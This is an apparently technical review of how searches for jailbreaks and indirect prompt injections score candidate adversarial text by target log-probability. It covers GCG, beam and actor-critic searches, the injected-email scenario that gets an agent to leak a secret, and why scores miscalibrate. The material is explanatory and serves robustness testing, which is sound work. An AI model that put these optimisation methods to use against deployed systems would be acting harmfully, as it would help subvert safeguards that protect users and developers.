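# Log-probability scores in searches for jailbreaks and prompt injections: calibration, averaging and length

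## How searches for adversarial text are scored by target probability

Automated robustness testing uses a computer to search for text that makes a language model misbehave, so that developers can find weaknesses before attackers do. A search may try hundreds of thousands of candidate texts, using a numerical score to choose which to keep. In many searches, the tester specifies an output that the model should never produce in the situation being tested, and the score is the probability the model assigns to that output when given the candidate text.

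Testers run such searches for two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while doing a legitimate task. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that the attack may work without any direct input from the user. Injection matters most for agents, which are models with access to tools, because a hijacked agent can act as well as write. It acts through tool calls, which are outputs that make the surrounding software run a function, such as sending an email or changing a calendar entry. In both kinds of attack, the adversarial text is the part that the search edits, such as a suffix at the end of a request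 or an instruction in an email.

The tester wants to know the success rate, the share of trials in which the model's actual output does what the attacker wanted. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a response drawn from the model passes a yes-or-no test for a jailbreak, and distinguishes it from the score that searches optimise in its place. The score's calibration is how well it predicts the success rate, and most problems with target probabilities come from poor calibration.

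### From next tokens to a score for a whole string

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same input can produce different answers.

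Write x for everything the model has read when its answer begins, adversarial text included. Write y for the target string, the output whose probability the search tries to raise, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for its n tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of the whole string is the chance of its first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

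A product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to handle comfortably. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum, the sum score:

S(x) = log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so S reaches zero only if the model is certain to produce y, and S has no lower limit. Search programs usually minimise −S, called the loss. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines its loss this way, and this loss is still a common measure. For example, *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents write new search algorithms, uses it to compare more than thirty earlier methods.

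Other researchers divide by the number of target tokens, as Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, do. That gives the mean score:

M(x) = S(x) / n

Suppose the target is a harmless phrase of four tokens, and after reading candidate A the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The string as a whole has probability 0.02. With natural logarithms, S is −3.91 and M is −0.98. Undoing the logarithm on M gives 0.38, the geometric mean of the four token probabilities, which is a long way from the 2% chance of seeing the phrase. (Perplexity, another number common in this literature, is one divided by that geometric mean.)

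The tester can compute S without having the model generate y, by appending the target string to the input, running the model once on the combined text, and reading off the probability it gave each target token. Each token is scored as if the model had already produced all the earlier target tokens. This is called teacher forcing, a term from language model training, where the true text replaces the model's own predictions. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) traces the practice to the chain rule, since every factor in the product is conditional on the true earlier tokens. Training adjusts the model to make given text probable, whereas a search adjusts only the input. Under teacher forcing, the fourth token's score describes a situation that may almost never arise, because the model would have to produce the first three tokens to reach it.

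The relation between S and the model's output depends on the decoding method. If the software samples from the unmodified probabilities, the answer begins with exactly y with probability p(y | x), and S is the logarithm of that probability. Greedy decoding produces y exactly when each target token is the most probable one at its position. A target token with probability 0.3 is chosen if every other token is less probable, but not if another token has probability 0.4, and S is the same in both cases. If p(y | x) is above one half, meaning the sum score is above −0.69, every target token also has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding must produce y.

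The choice between sum and mean looks as if it should matter a great deal. Within a search on a single target it does not matter at all:

For one fixed target, n is the same positive number for every candidate, so S(x) > S(x′) exactly when S(x)/n > S(x′)/n.

Candidate B raises the first probability in the example from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its sum is −3.22, against −3.91 for candidate A, and its mean is −0.80, against −0.98. B scores higher on both measures. The sum and the mean rank any two candidates in the same order when the target string is the same, so a search that only compares candidates on one target string would keep the same texts under either score.

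This result doesn't hold when a search adds up losses over several targets of different lengths, as Zou and colleagues do when they look for a single suffix that works on many requests, each with its own target. Dividing each loss by its target's length, n, would then change how much each request counts, and could change which suffix scores best. The result also doesn't hold when the search adds a second term to the loss. Thompson and Sklar, for example, add a penalty for adversarial text that reads like gibberish. If that penalty is fixed, summing the loss over a thirty-token target gives the loss thirty times as much weight relative to the penalty as averaging it would.

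### Propose, score, keep

Du and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens allows over 10¹⁰⁰ different twenty-token suffixes. That is too many to try, so searches improve a candidate step by step. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) finds that most attacks that adapt to a defense repeat the same loop: propose candidates, score them, use the scores to choose which to keep, and update the search before the next round. The methods differ mainly in how they propose candidates.

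Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023, and some thirty later methods descend from it. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes one token at a time. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens, which gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other vocabulary token replaced the current one. GCG lists the most promising replacements for every position, draws a random batch of them, runs the model to find the true loss for each, and keeps the replacement with the lowest loss. Because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates and chooses among them by true loss, the gradient need not be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by using a predicted gradient instead of a computed one.

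Nasr and colleagues calculate that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix of twenty tokens. An error in the score that seems small in a single comparison can therefore affect the search many times.

The tester also has to choose the target y. Zou and colleagues use an affirmative opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. They decided against a complete harmful answer because it would prescribe one correct output where many would do, and would tie the suffix to a single request. They also decided against using the first token alone, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" very likely without getting the request answered. Using the longer opening assumes that a model that has started to comply will usually continue.

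GCG needs access to the model's internals because it computes gradients. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes two searches that need only the probabilities of the model's output. The beam search starts with a plain request that the agent carry out the malicious action. If the agent does not comply, the search adds random tokens to the end of the request, measures the probability of success again, and keeps the tokens only if the probability has risen. In the actor-critic search, a second model, controlled by the attacker, writes a candidate in ordinary language, receives its probability score, and uses the score to revise the text.

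Attackers who can see only the model's finished text cannot compute S. Nasr and colleagues treat text-only access as a separate level, below access to the model's output probabilities and full access to the model. Developers testing their own models are not restricted in this way.

### Why searches use a probability at all

Running the model and checking whether the attack worked would be a more direct test, but at the start of a search the attack practically never works. Thompson and Sklar tested Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with a request for dangerous instructions. The model gave "Here" a probability of about four in a million as the start of its answer, and "Sure" a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A tester would need to sample some 250,000 answers to expect one beginning with "Here", and more than a hundred trillion to expect one beginning with "Sure". If an edit to the adversarial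 text doubled the probability of "Here", a few hundred answers sampled before the edit and a few hundred sampled after it would almost certainly all be failures. The log-probability would rise by 0.69, which a tester could measure with one run of the model.

Nasr and colleagues note that a yes-or-no score does not distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones, so the search in effect becomes random. But they found log-probability "also not useful" in their own search, and instead used the text of the model's responses together with a score from 1 to 10 that a separate critic model gave each attempt. Their remark is brief and hard to read as a general verdict, since their reinforcement-learning attack in the same paper used the perplexity of the target string as part or all of its score. *AutoPI* (2026), a recent search for prompt injections, also does without target probabilities. It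 runs the agent, uses the benchmark's own checker to determine whether the attack succeeded, and uses a judge model to diagnose the failures.

*Claudini* provides some direct evidence that the score can track success. It attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, using a target string that amounts to a benign verdict. It then measured success under greedy decoding on 40 held-out harmful requests. Across five search methods, average losses of 0.23, 0.37, 0.91, 1.02 and 1.23 went with success rates of 80%, 75%, 48%, 40% and 30%. Methods with lower loss always had higher success rates, and the rates roughly match the target's probability, since a summed loss of 0.23 corresponds to a string probability of 0.79 and one of 1.23 to 0.29.

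However, these are averages for finished attacks, when the target has already become fairly likely. A search spends much of its time comparing poor candidates, for which the target is far less likely. The same experiment also shows that a low loss on one request can be misleading about others. On the single request that the team used for optimisation, the three older methods reached losses of 0.03 or less, well below those of the two new methods, but they had the three lowest success rates on the held-out requests.

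A second result from *Claudini* is more favourable. Its agents developed search methods only to lower the loss on random ten-token strings, not to carry out any particular attack. The best of these methods then succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best older method. But the attack was to make the model output the word "Hacked", so producing the target string was nearly the same as succeeding, which is true of few real attacks.

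Du and colleagues offer a more theoretical defence of the score. They argue that a suffix works by leading the model to give harmful completions a high probability, however the attacker found it, and that the loss captures this weakness. This seems right about harmful completions taken together, but the score measures the probability of only one of them.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the beam search and the actor-critic search, which Google DeepMind used to test its own Gemini models. In the central scenario, an agent can read and send emails for a user. Each trial gives the agent a synthetic conversation history in which the user has mentioned a made-up secret, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent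 makes a tool call that sends the secret to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only summarises the email.

The attacker does not know what the conversation contains, so the same planted text has to work on many different histories. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) therefore measures the success rate on 500 scenarios held out from the search. This task is harder than getting a model to produce any bad answer at all. It also adds a second reason why a high score may not lead to success, since the text that scores best during the search may not work on other conversations.

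The actor-critic and beam searches both need a score while they run, and in Google's account it is the probability of a successful attack. A successful attack can take many forms, so a tester who wants such a number has to approximate it. One way is to take the mean log-probability of the malicious tool call and subtract the mean log-probability of a refusal:

score(x) = M_call(x) − M_refusal(x)

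Both terms use teacher forcing, each with its own fixed string. A score of zero means that the tool call and the refusal have the same geometric mean probability per token, and a positive score means that the tool call's is higher. Because the score is a difference, a candidate can improve it by making the refusal less likely, even if the tool call becomes no more likely.

Sum and mean are not equivalent for this difference, because the two strings can have different lengths. For example, a tool call might have 20 tokens and a refusal 5. One edit raises only the call's sum score, by 4, or 0.2 per token. Another lowers only the refusal's sum score, by 2, or 0.4 per token. The first edit ranks higher by the difference of sums, but the second ranks higher by the difference of means.

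Scoring adversarial text by target probability has four potential problems. The score may be poorly calibrated, so that a better score is only weak evidence of a higher success rate while the malicious call remains unlikely. Averaging over tokens can hide an improbable first token, so a call that the model would almost never begin may still score well because its later tokens are likely. The length of the target string affects the score for reasons unrelated to how well the attack works. Finally, the score measures the probability of one exact string, but an agent could leak the same secret through many differently worded calls.

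## Why the score predicts success poorly when the target is unlikely

A search score is well calibrated if candidates with the same score succeed about equally often and the tester knows roughly how often that is. This differs from a model's calibration about facts, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are true. When the software samples from the unmodified probabilities, the sum score gives the exact chance of one string, even if the model is wrong about history or chemistry. The score is unreliable for predicting how often the attack as a whole succeeds.

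A score can also rank candidates correctly without showing how often they succeed. Suppose three candidates score 1, 2 and 3 and have success rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. A tester who saw only the 3 could not tell whether the attack works once in a thousand attempts or nine times in ten. Conversely, a score that gave every candidate the batch's average success rate would be right on average but useless for choosing between them. A search mainly needs the ranking, while someone deciding whether to release a model needs the rate. If the ranking is right, the tester can estimate rates from scores by running trials at several score levels and fitting a curve, but this cannot correct a wrong ranking.

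### Two strings out of many

The malicious-minus-refusal score can get the ranking wrong. Take a malicious tool call of 20 tokens and a refusal of 8 tokens, under two different candidate texts:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the tool call | −2.0 | −0.05 |
| Mean score of the refusal | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Malicious-minus-refusal score | +1.0 | +0.45 |
| Sum score of the tool call | −40 | −1 |
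| Probability of the tool call | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.37 |
| Sum score of the refusal | −24 | −4 |
| Probability of the refusal | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.02 |

The search would keep the candidate in case 1, where the tool call will never appear in practice and the refusal string is about 9 million times likelier. It would discard the candidate in case 2, where more than a third of sampled answers begin with the tool call. A score of +1.0 does not correspond to any particular success rate. A tool call with a mean log-probability of −0.05 and a refusal with a mean of −1.05 also give +1.0, but the tool call's probability is then 0.37.

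Taking the difference of the sums would rank these two cases correctly, at −16 and +3, but it would not fix the calibration. The difference is the log-odds of the tool call against the refusal, so it would determine the success rate if the model had to output one or the other. If the tool call has a sum score of −40 and the refusal −50, the difference is +10, which would mean a 99.995% chance of the tool call in a two-way choice. But the model can output anything, and the tool call's probability is still 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nearly all the probability is on other outputs, such as a summary of the email, a question to the user or a refusal in different words.

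*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that in Google DeepMind's actor-critic search, the difference between the two strings' log-probabilities did not reliably predict whether the malicious output would appear, especially when both strings were improbable. Using only the malicious string's log-probability brought no practical improvement. The paper gives no correlation or calibration curve, so the severity of the problem is unclear. The search still produced working attacks against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, where its best texts succeeded on between 12% and 99% of test conversations, depending on the scenario.

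Making refusal less likely also does not necessarily make the model's answers more harmful. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) found that, for most models and attacks, optimisation mainly reduced the refusal rate and did not make the compliant answers more harmful.

### Why low probabilities are the worst case

Suppose that any answer beginning with y counts as a success, as it does when y is a complete malicious tool call and the software samples from the unmodified probabilities. Write r(x) for the success rate. Then

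p(y | x) ≤ r(x) ≤ 1

The success rate equals p(y | x) plus the combined probability of all the other outputs that would count as successes, so p(y | x) is a lower limit. In case 2 this limit is 0.37, so the true rate is less than three times as high. In case 1 the limit is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the true rate could be that low, or one in a million, or one in two if the model often words the tool call differently. The target's probability therefore narrows the range of possible success rates substantially only when it is high. This may be why *Claudini* found such a close match between loss and success, since its finished attacks had already made the target fairly likely. When the target is only an affirmative opening, p(y | x) is not even a lower limit, because the model can begin to comply and then stop.

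Low scores are also hard to check. In 500 trials, a tester should expect a string with a sum score below −6.2 to appear less than once on average. Strings with sum scores of −10 and −40 will both almost certainly fail to appear, although the first is some ten trillion times likelier. A search relies on such differences to make progress, but no practical number of trials could show whether they correspond to differences in success.

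Teacher forcing is another source of error. If the model begins a tool call once in a billion answers, an edit that makes the target's other 19 tokens much more likely can raise the sum score by 30 or more, but the chance that the model writes the whole target stays below one in a billion.

### How well the loss picks out working attacks

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, tested how well the loss predicts success by running every suffix that GCG sampled. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta, with 30 harmful requests. The lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 20% of the requests. At least one sampled suffix succeeded on 77% of them, and these requests had an average of about 12,300 working suffixes each.

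Much of that increase comes from having more attempts. GCG sampled up to 256,000 suffixes per request, and roughly one in twenty worked on the requests that could be broken at all. A random pick would have succeeded considerably less than 20% of the time, so choosing by loss did help. Liao and Sun also observe that suffixes with lower loss had a higher chance of success. But on more than half of the requests, GCG returned a suffix that failed even though it had sampled others that worked. On Vicuna-7B, which is easier to attack, the lowest-loss suffix alone succeeded on 93% of requests.

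In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps of a 500-step GCG run and measured each one's success rate. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful of the final 50 had the lowest loss. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the best candidates in a late batch tend to have similar losses, and a score can get their order wrong while still separating good candidates from bad ones over the whole run. Both teams blame the first target token, whose probability can remain low even when the overall loss is low.

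The same weakness appears in searches for harmless prompts. *GFlowPO* (2026) searches for prompts that help a model classify text. It sampled 1,000 prompts and compared two predictors of test accuracy: the log-probability of the correct answers in the training examples, and the share of training examples the model got right. Log-probability was the worse predictor on all six tasks, so *GFlowPO* optimised training accuracy directly. This was possible because an ordinary prompt, unlike an untested prompt injection, already gets many answers right.

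### Decoding settings change the success rate

The score doesn't include the probabilities of rival tokens, which also determine what greedy decoding produces. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker wants a classifier to choose any wrong class, and searches for the input that makes the right class least probable. With 1,000 classes, the model might give the right class slightly more than 0.1% on input A, and every other class 0.1% or slightly less. On input B, it might give the right class just under 50% and one wrong class just over 50%. A scores better for the attacker, but the model still chooses the right class for A and a wrong one for B. In case 1, greedy decoding could produce the whole tool call if each token had a probability of 0.135 and no rival was ever more probable.

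Many systems exclude improbable tokens when sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. A target token outside the set can never appear, even though its log-probability in the unmodified distribution is finite. Suppose the first token of a tool call has a probability of 0.01, top-p is set to 0.95, and more probable tokens already add up to 0.95. An edit that triples the token's probability improves the score by 1.1, but the token still can't appear if the more probable tokens add up to at least 0.95. Once they fall below 0.95, its chance of being sampled jumps from zero to about 3%.

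A cut-off can also make success more frequent than the score implies. If every token in case 2 has a probability of 0.951, then with top-p at 0.95 each is the only token left at its position, so the string appears every time even though its unmodified probability is 0.37. The tester could make the probability exact again by applying the cut-off before computing the score. But if the cut-off removed any token of the target, the score would be minus infinity, and the tester could no longer tell a promising failure from a hopeless one.

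The number of samples also matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models trained for safety 313 harmful requests with no adversarial text. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% received at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

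The success rate depends on the judge too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models. Attacks using languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, but 2.7% according to a judge model with stricter instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. A score calibrated for one combination of decoding settings, attempts and judge may therefore be badly calibrated for another.

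### Noisy or partial access to probabilities

Outside evaluators often lack exact probabilities. Google DeepMind accounts for attackers who can only approximate the probabilities, and *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) notes that some deployed models do not provide log-probabilities.

Approximation errors distort the score most when the target is unlikely. Adding 0.001 to a probability of 0.37 raises its logarithm by about 0.003. Adding the same amount to a probability of one in a million makes the target look about a thousand times more likely and raises the logarithm by 6.9. If a service reports only the few most likely tokens at each position, an unlikely target token may be missing, in which case the evaluator learns only that its probability is below that of the least likely token shown.

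A search also makes noise worse because it tends to select candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 512 candidates are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best measured score will be about 0.9 too high on average, and the search will keep that candidate because of the error. Measuring the leading candidates again would remove much of this bias, but it would take more queries.

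*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) reports an erratic loss even with direct access to the model, LLaDA, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In one of three types of attack, the share of searches that found a working text at some step was 11 percentage points higher than the share that ended with one. The study is small and the model is unusual, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

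### Using log-probabilities to estimate rare outputs

Log-probabilities can still help to measure improbable behaviour if the tester uses them differently. In principle, a perfectly calibrated score exists. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the probability, given the text so far, that the finished answer will contain the failure. Before the first token, this probability is the success rate itself, so computing it means solving the original problem. Enumerating the possible answers is infeasible, since even GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens.

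Researchers therefore estimate the rate, often by importance sampling. They draw outputs from an altered distribution q in which the rare behaviour is common, and then correct for the alteration. For k sampled outputs o₁, …, oₖ, the estimate is

r(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(oᵢ) × p(oᵢ | x) / q(oᵢ | x)

where h is 1 if the output counts as a success and 0 otherwise. If the altered model writes some harmful answer a thousand times as often as the original, each appearance counts for one thousandth. The log-probabilities supply the ratio p/q, and they belong to outputs that the altered model actually produced.

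Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem in which the input is random and the output deterministic. They estimated how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found the true values from about 4 billion model runs for each type of input, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. One importance sampling method turned GCG's token replacements into a random walk that favoured inputs on which the target token scored highly, and reweighted the results. An extrapolation method fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. But the models had at most four layers, and the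 target was always a single token.

Many of Wu and Hilton's raw estimates were zero, which their measure of error could not handle, so they used the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's output. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a tester would not have the true probabilities in practice. They propose a measure that stays finite for zero estimates and lets the tester decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own method beat or nearly tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when the two errors were weighted about equally, but the extrapolation, which tends to overestimate, could score better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily.

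In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst query in a set will be as the set grows. They take the probability p that each query produces the behaviour and compute −log(−log p). Among the highest values, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given value falls roughly linearly as that value rises. They fit a line to the ten highest values from 100 to 1,000 queries and extend it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method.

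In these forecasts p was the probability of one exact harmful string, which a single model run can measure. This probability followed a regular pattern across queries, but the results do not establish that it equals the chance of a harmful answer, and Jones and colleagues say that it may not. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted those containing a revealing keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although sampling on this scale can only measure fairly common behaviour. Their method also assumes that future queries resemble the evaluation queries, whereas a search edits its candidates to raise the score.

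Angell and colleagues use a judge's verdict on the whole answer instead of checking for an exact string. They create the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They also found that the rate for one wording can differ greatly from the rate for another. In one case, the most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45.

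For rarer events, Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the behaviour more often. They tested over 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For events below 10⁻⁷ in the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events fell within about a factor of sixteen of the true probability on average. They also tested a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) that repeatedly edits an answer. It found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

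Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. Their method generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals to copy the promising ones and drop some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. On a story-writing task where toxic text had a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the truth for three versions of the method, while the averages for two rival methods, one of them Angell and colleagues', were off by 10.5% and 34.7%. But the most accurate version's average of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ came with a spread of ±2.07 × 10⁻⁵ across runs, so a single run could easily be off by more than the probability it was estimating.

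These estimators need too many samples to replace the score inside a search. At 500 samples per candidate, the 256,000 candidates of a standard GCG run would require 128 million answers. But a tester can use them on a few finished attacks to estimate how often each one causes a failure. Yang and colleagues point out that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs.

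## How a good average can hide an unlikely opening token

Liao and Sun examined low-loss suffixes that had failed and found that the model was far less likely to produce the first target token than the later ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect the same cause and call it token shift. A low loss can hide such a token because the score adds up the log-probabilities of all the target tokens, so small gains on many easy tokens can outweigh one token that the model will almost never produce.

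### A 20-token example

Take one target string of 20 tokens and two adversarial texts, A and B:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening token | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| Probability of each of the other 19 tokens | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Sum score | −9.40 | −10.22 |
| Mean score | −0.470 | −0.511 |
| Probability of the exact string | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Does greedy decoding produce the target? | No | Yes |

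A's log-probability is 8.70 lower than B's on the opening token but 0.50 higher on each of the other 19, a total gain of 9.51 on those tokens. A therefore has the higher sum and, because the target is the same, the higher mean, so a search would keep A and discard B. Yet greedy decoding produces the whole target under B, because every target token has a probability above one half. Under A it picks a different first token, because in practice some other token always has a probability above 0.0001.

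Using the sum instead of the mean does not fix this, because the sum measures the probability of the exact string, and an attack can usually succeed without it. If the software samples from the unmodified probabilities, the sum correctly ranks A as more likely to produce the exact string, about once in 12,000 answers compared with once in 27,000 for B.

Under B, 60% of sampled answers begin with the target's opening token, compared with 0.01% under A. If we count only successes that begin this way, A's success rate cannot exceed one in 10,000, even if every answer with that opening does what the attacker wanted. B's success rate is 0.6 times the share of its answers with that opening that succeed, so B is certainly the better attack if that share is more than one in 6,000. If only the exact target string counted as a success, the share would be about one in 16,000, and A would be better.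 The score fails here because the opening largely determines how the rest of the answer goes, and because an answer can often depart from the target later and still do what the attacker wanted.

The mean has a second fault, which is that its value looks high. A's mean corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.62 per token, which suggests a fairly likely output. The opening token can't be less probable than the whole string, so

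p(y₁ | x) ≥ exp(S) = exp(n × M)

With a mean of −0.470 over 20 tokens, the opening token's probability could be as low as about 0.00008. Adding more easily predicted tokens to the end of the target would raise A's mean without making the opening more likely.

A longer target can hide a less likely opening token. Suppose each of B's tokens still has a probability of 0.6, and each of A's tokens after the opening still has 0.99. With a target of 5 tokens, A outscores B only if its opening token has a probability above 8%. That threshold falls to 0.004% with 20 tokens and to about one in 76 billion with 50.

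A search that keeps A may still make progress. The opening accounts for 98% of A's loss, and the other 19 tokens together could improve the score by only 0.19, so nearly all further improvement has to come from making the opening more likely. Keeping A does the most harm if the search ends before the opening improves, or if no small edit to the text makes the opening much more likely.

### What AmpleGCG found

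In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun tested every suffix that GCG sampled in 1,000 steps against Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used greedy decoding and counted an attack as successful only if a keyword check and a judge model both classed the answer as harmful.

A plot for one randomly chosen request shows the loss of the candidate suffixes at each step and which ones worked. Some suffixes with a low loss failed, and at each step many with a higher loss succeeded. The paper also concludes from this plot that lower loss helps. Because the plot covers only one request, it can show that low-loss failures and higher-loss successes exist, but not how common they are.

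To find out why low-loss suffixes failed, Liao and Sun collected suffixes that failed despite having the lowest loss the search had reached so far. Using teacher forcing, they recorded each target token's rank among all the tokens the model could have produced at that position. From the second position on, the target token ranked at or near the top. The first target token ranked much lower, which matches the pattern of text A, and the model began its actual answers with a refusal.

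The ranks come only from failures, so they do not show how much better the first token ranked in suffixes that worked. Liao and Sun also tried giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but many of these failures remained.

When Liao and Sun tested every candidate, success rose from 20% to 77% of 30 requests, which reflected both the weakness of the loss and the benefit of many more attempts. A second experiment separates the two effects better. They searched for one suffix that would work on 25 other requests at once, and kept only the lowest-loss suffix from each step, at most 1,000 in total. On the same 30 test requests, the suffix with the lowest loss overall succeeded on 23%, while at least one of the kept suffixes succeeded on 83%. Each request that they could break had 129 working suffixes on average. The loss had already selected all of these from a much larger number of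 candidates, so it was useful for drawing up a shortlist, although it was poor at picking the one suffix to use.

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) conclude that a low loss is neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak. They also report that the judge model in the earlier experiments often counted harmless answers as jailbreaks if they did not refuse. They rechecked the original AmpleGCG, a model that Liao and Sun had trained to write new suffixes like those that worked. When a stricter second judge also had to agree, its success rate with 100 suffixes per request fell from 93% to 81%. The 77% figure is probably too high for the same reason, since one false positive among thousands of suffixes is enough to make a request count as broken.

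### Why the opening decides so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a model's output. They gave 330 harmful requests to chat models and their base models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made its base model, which had received no safety training, begin with phrases of this kind, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A base model already tends to continue a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can appear to work even if it teaches the model little more than how to begin a refusal.

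To check for this shortcut in training, they compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each token of harmful answers. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They also supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the chat model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer 42% of the time with 5 tokens supplied, 52% with 10 and 57% with 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the effect.

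Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leaves the rest of the answer at probability one. The whole answer then has zero probability, but only because of its first token. Text A is a milder version of this case.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" suggests that ordinary training methods are likely to make a model's safety depend on the first few tokens of its answer. People rarely write example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for answers it generates. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises the model for how it continues after a harmful beginning.

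*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation of why training on refusals changes the early tokens most. If a model is already nearly certain of a token, a small change to its weights barely alters that token's probability. The proof assumes that late tokens are close to certain, but the paper's measurements support this only loosely. Lyu, Cai and colleagues measured the probability that two base Llama models gave to each successive token in one refusal and one harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests. For both kinds of answer, it rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at values they describe as around 0.5.

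An adversarial text may therefore contribute little to a good score on the later target tokens. Teacher forcing supplies the opening, and the model may continue it in the same direction under almost any candidate. If the later tokens scored equally well under every candidate, the mean would still rank candidates by their openings, though its value would be misleading. The ranking goes wrong when candidates differ on the later tokens, as A and B do.

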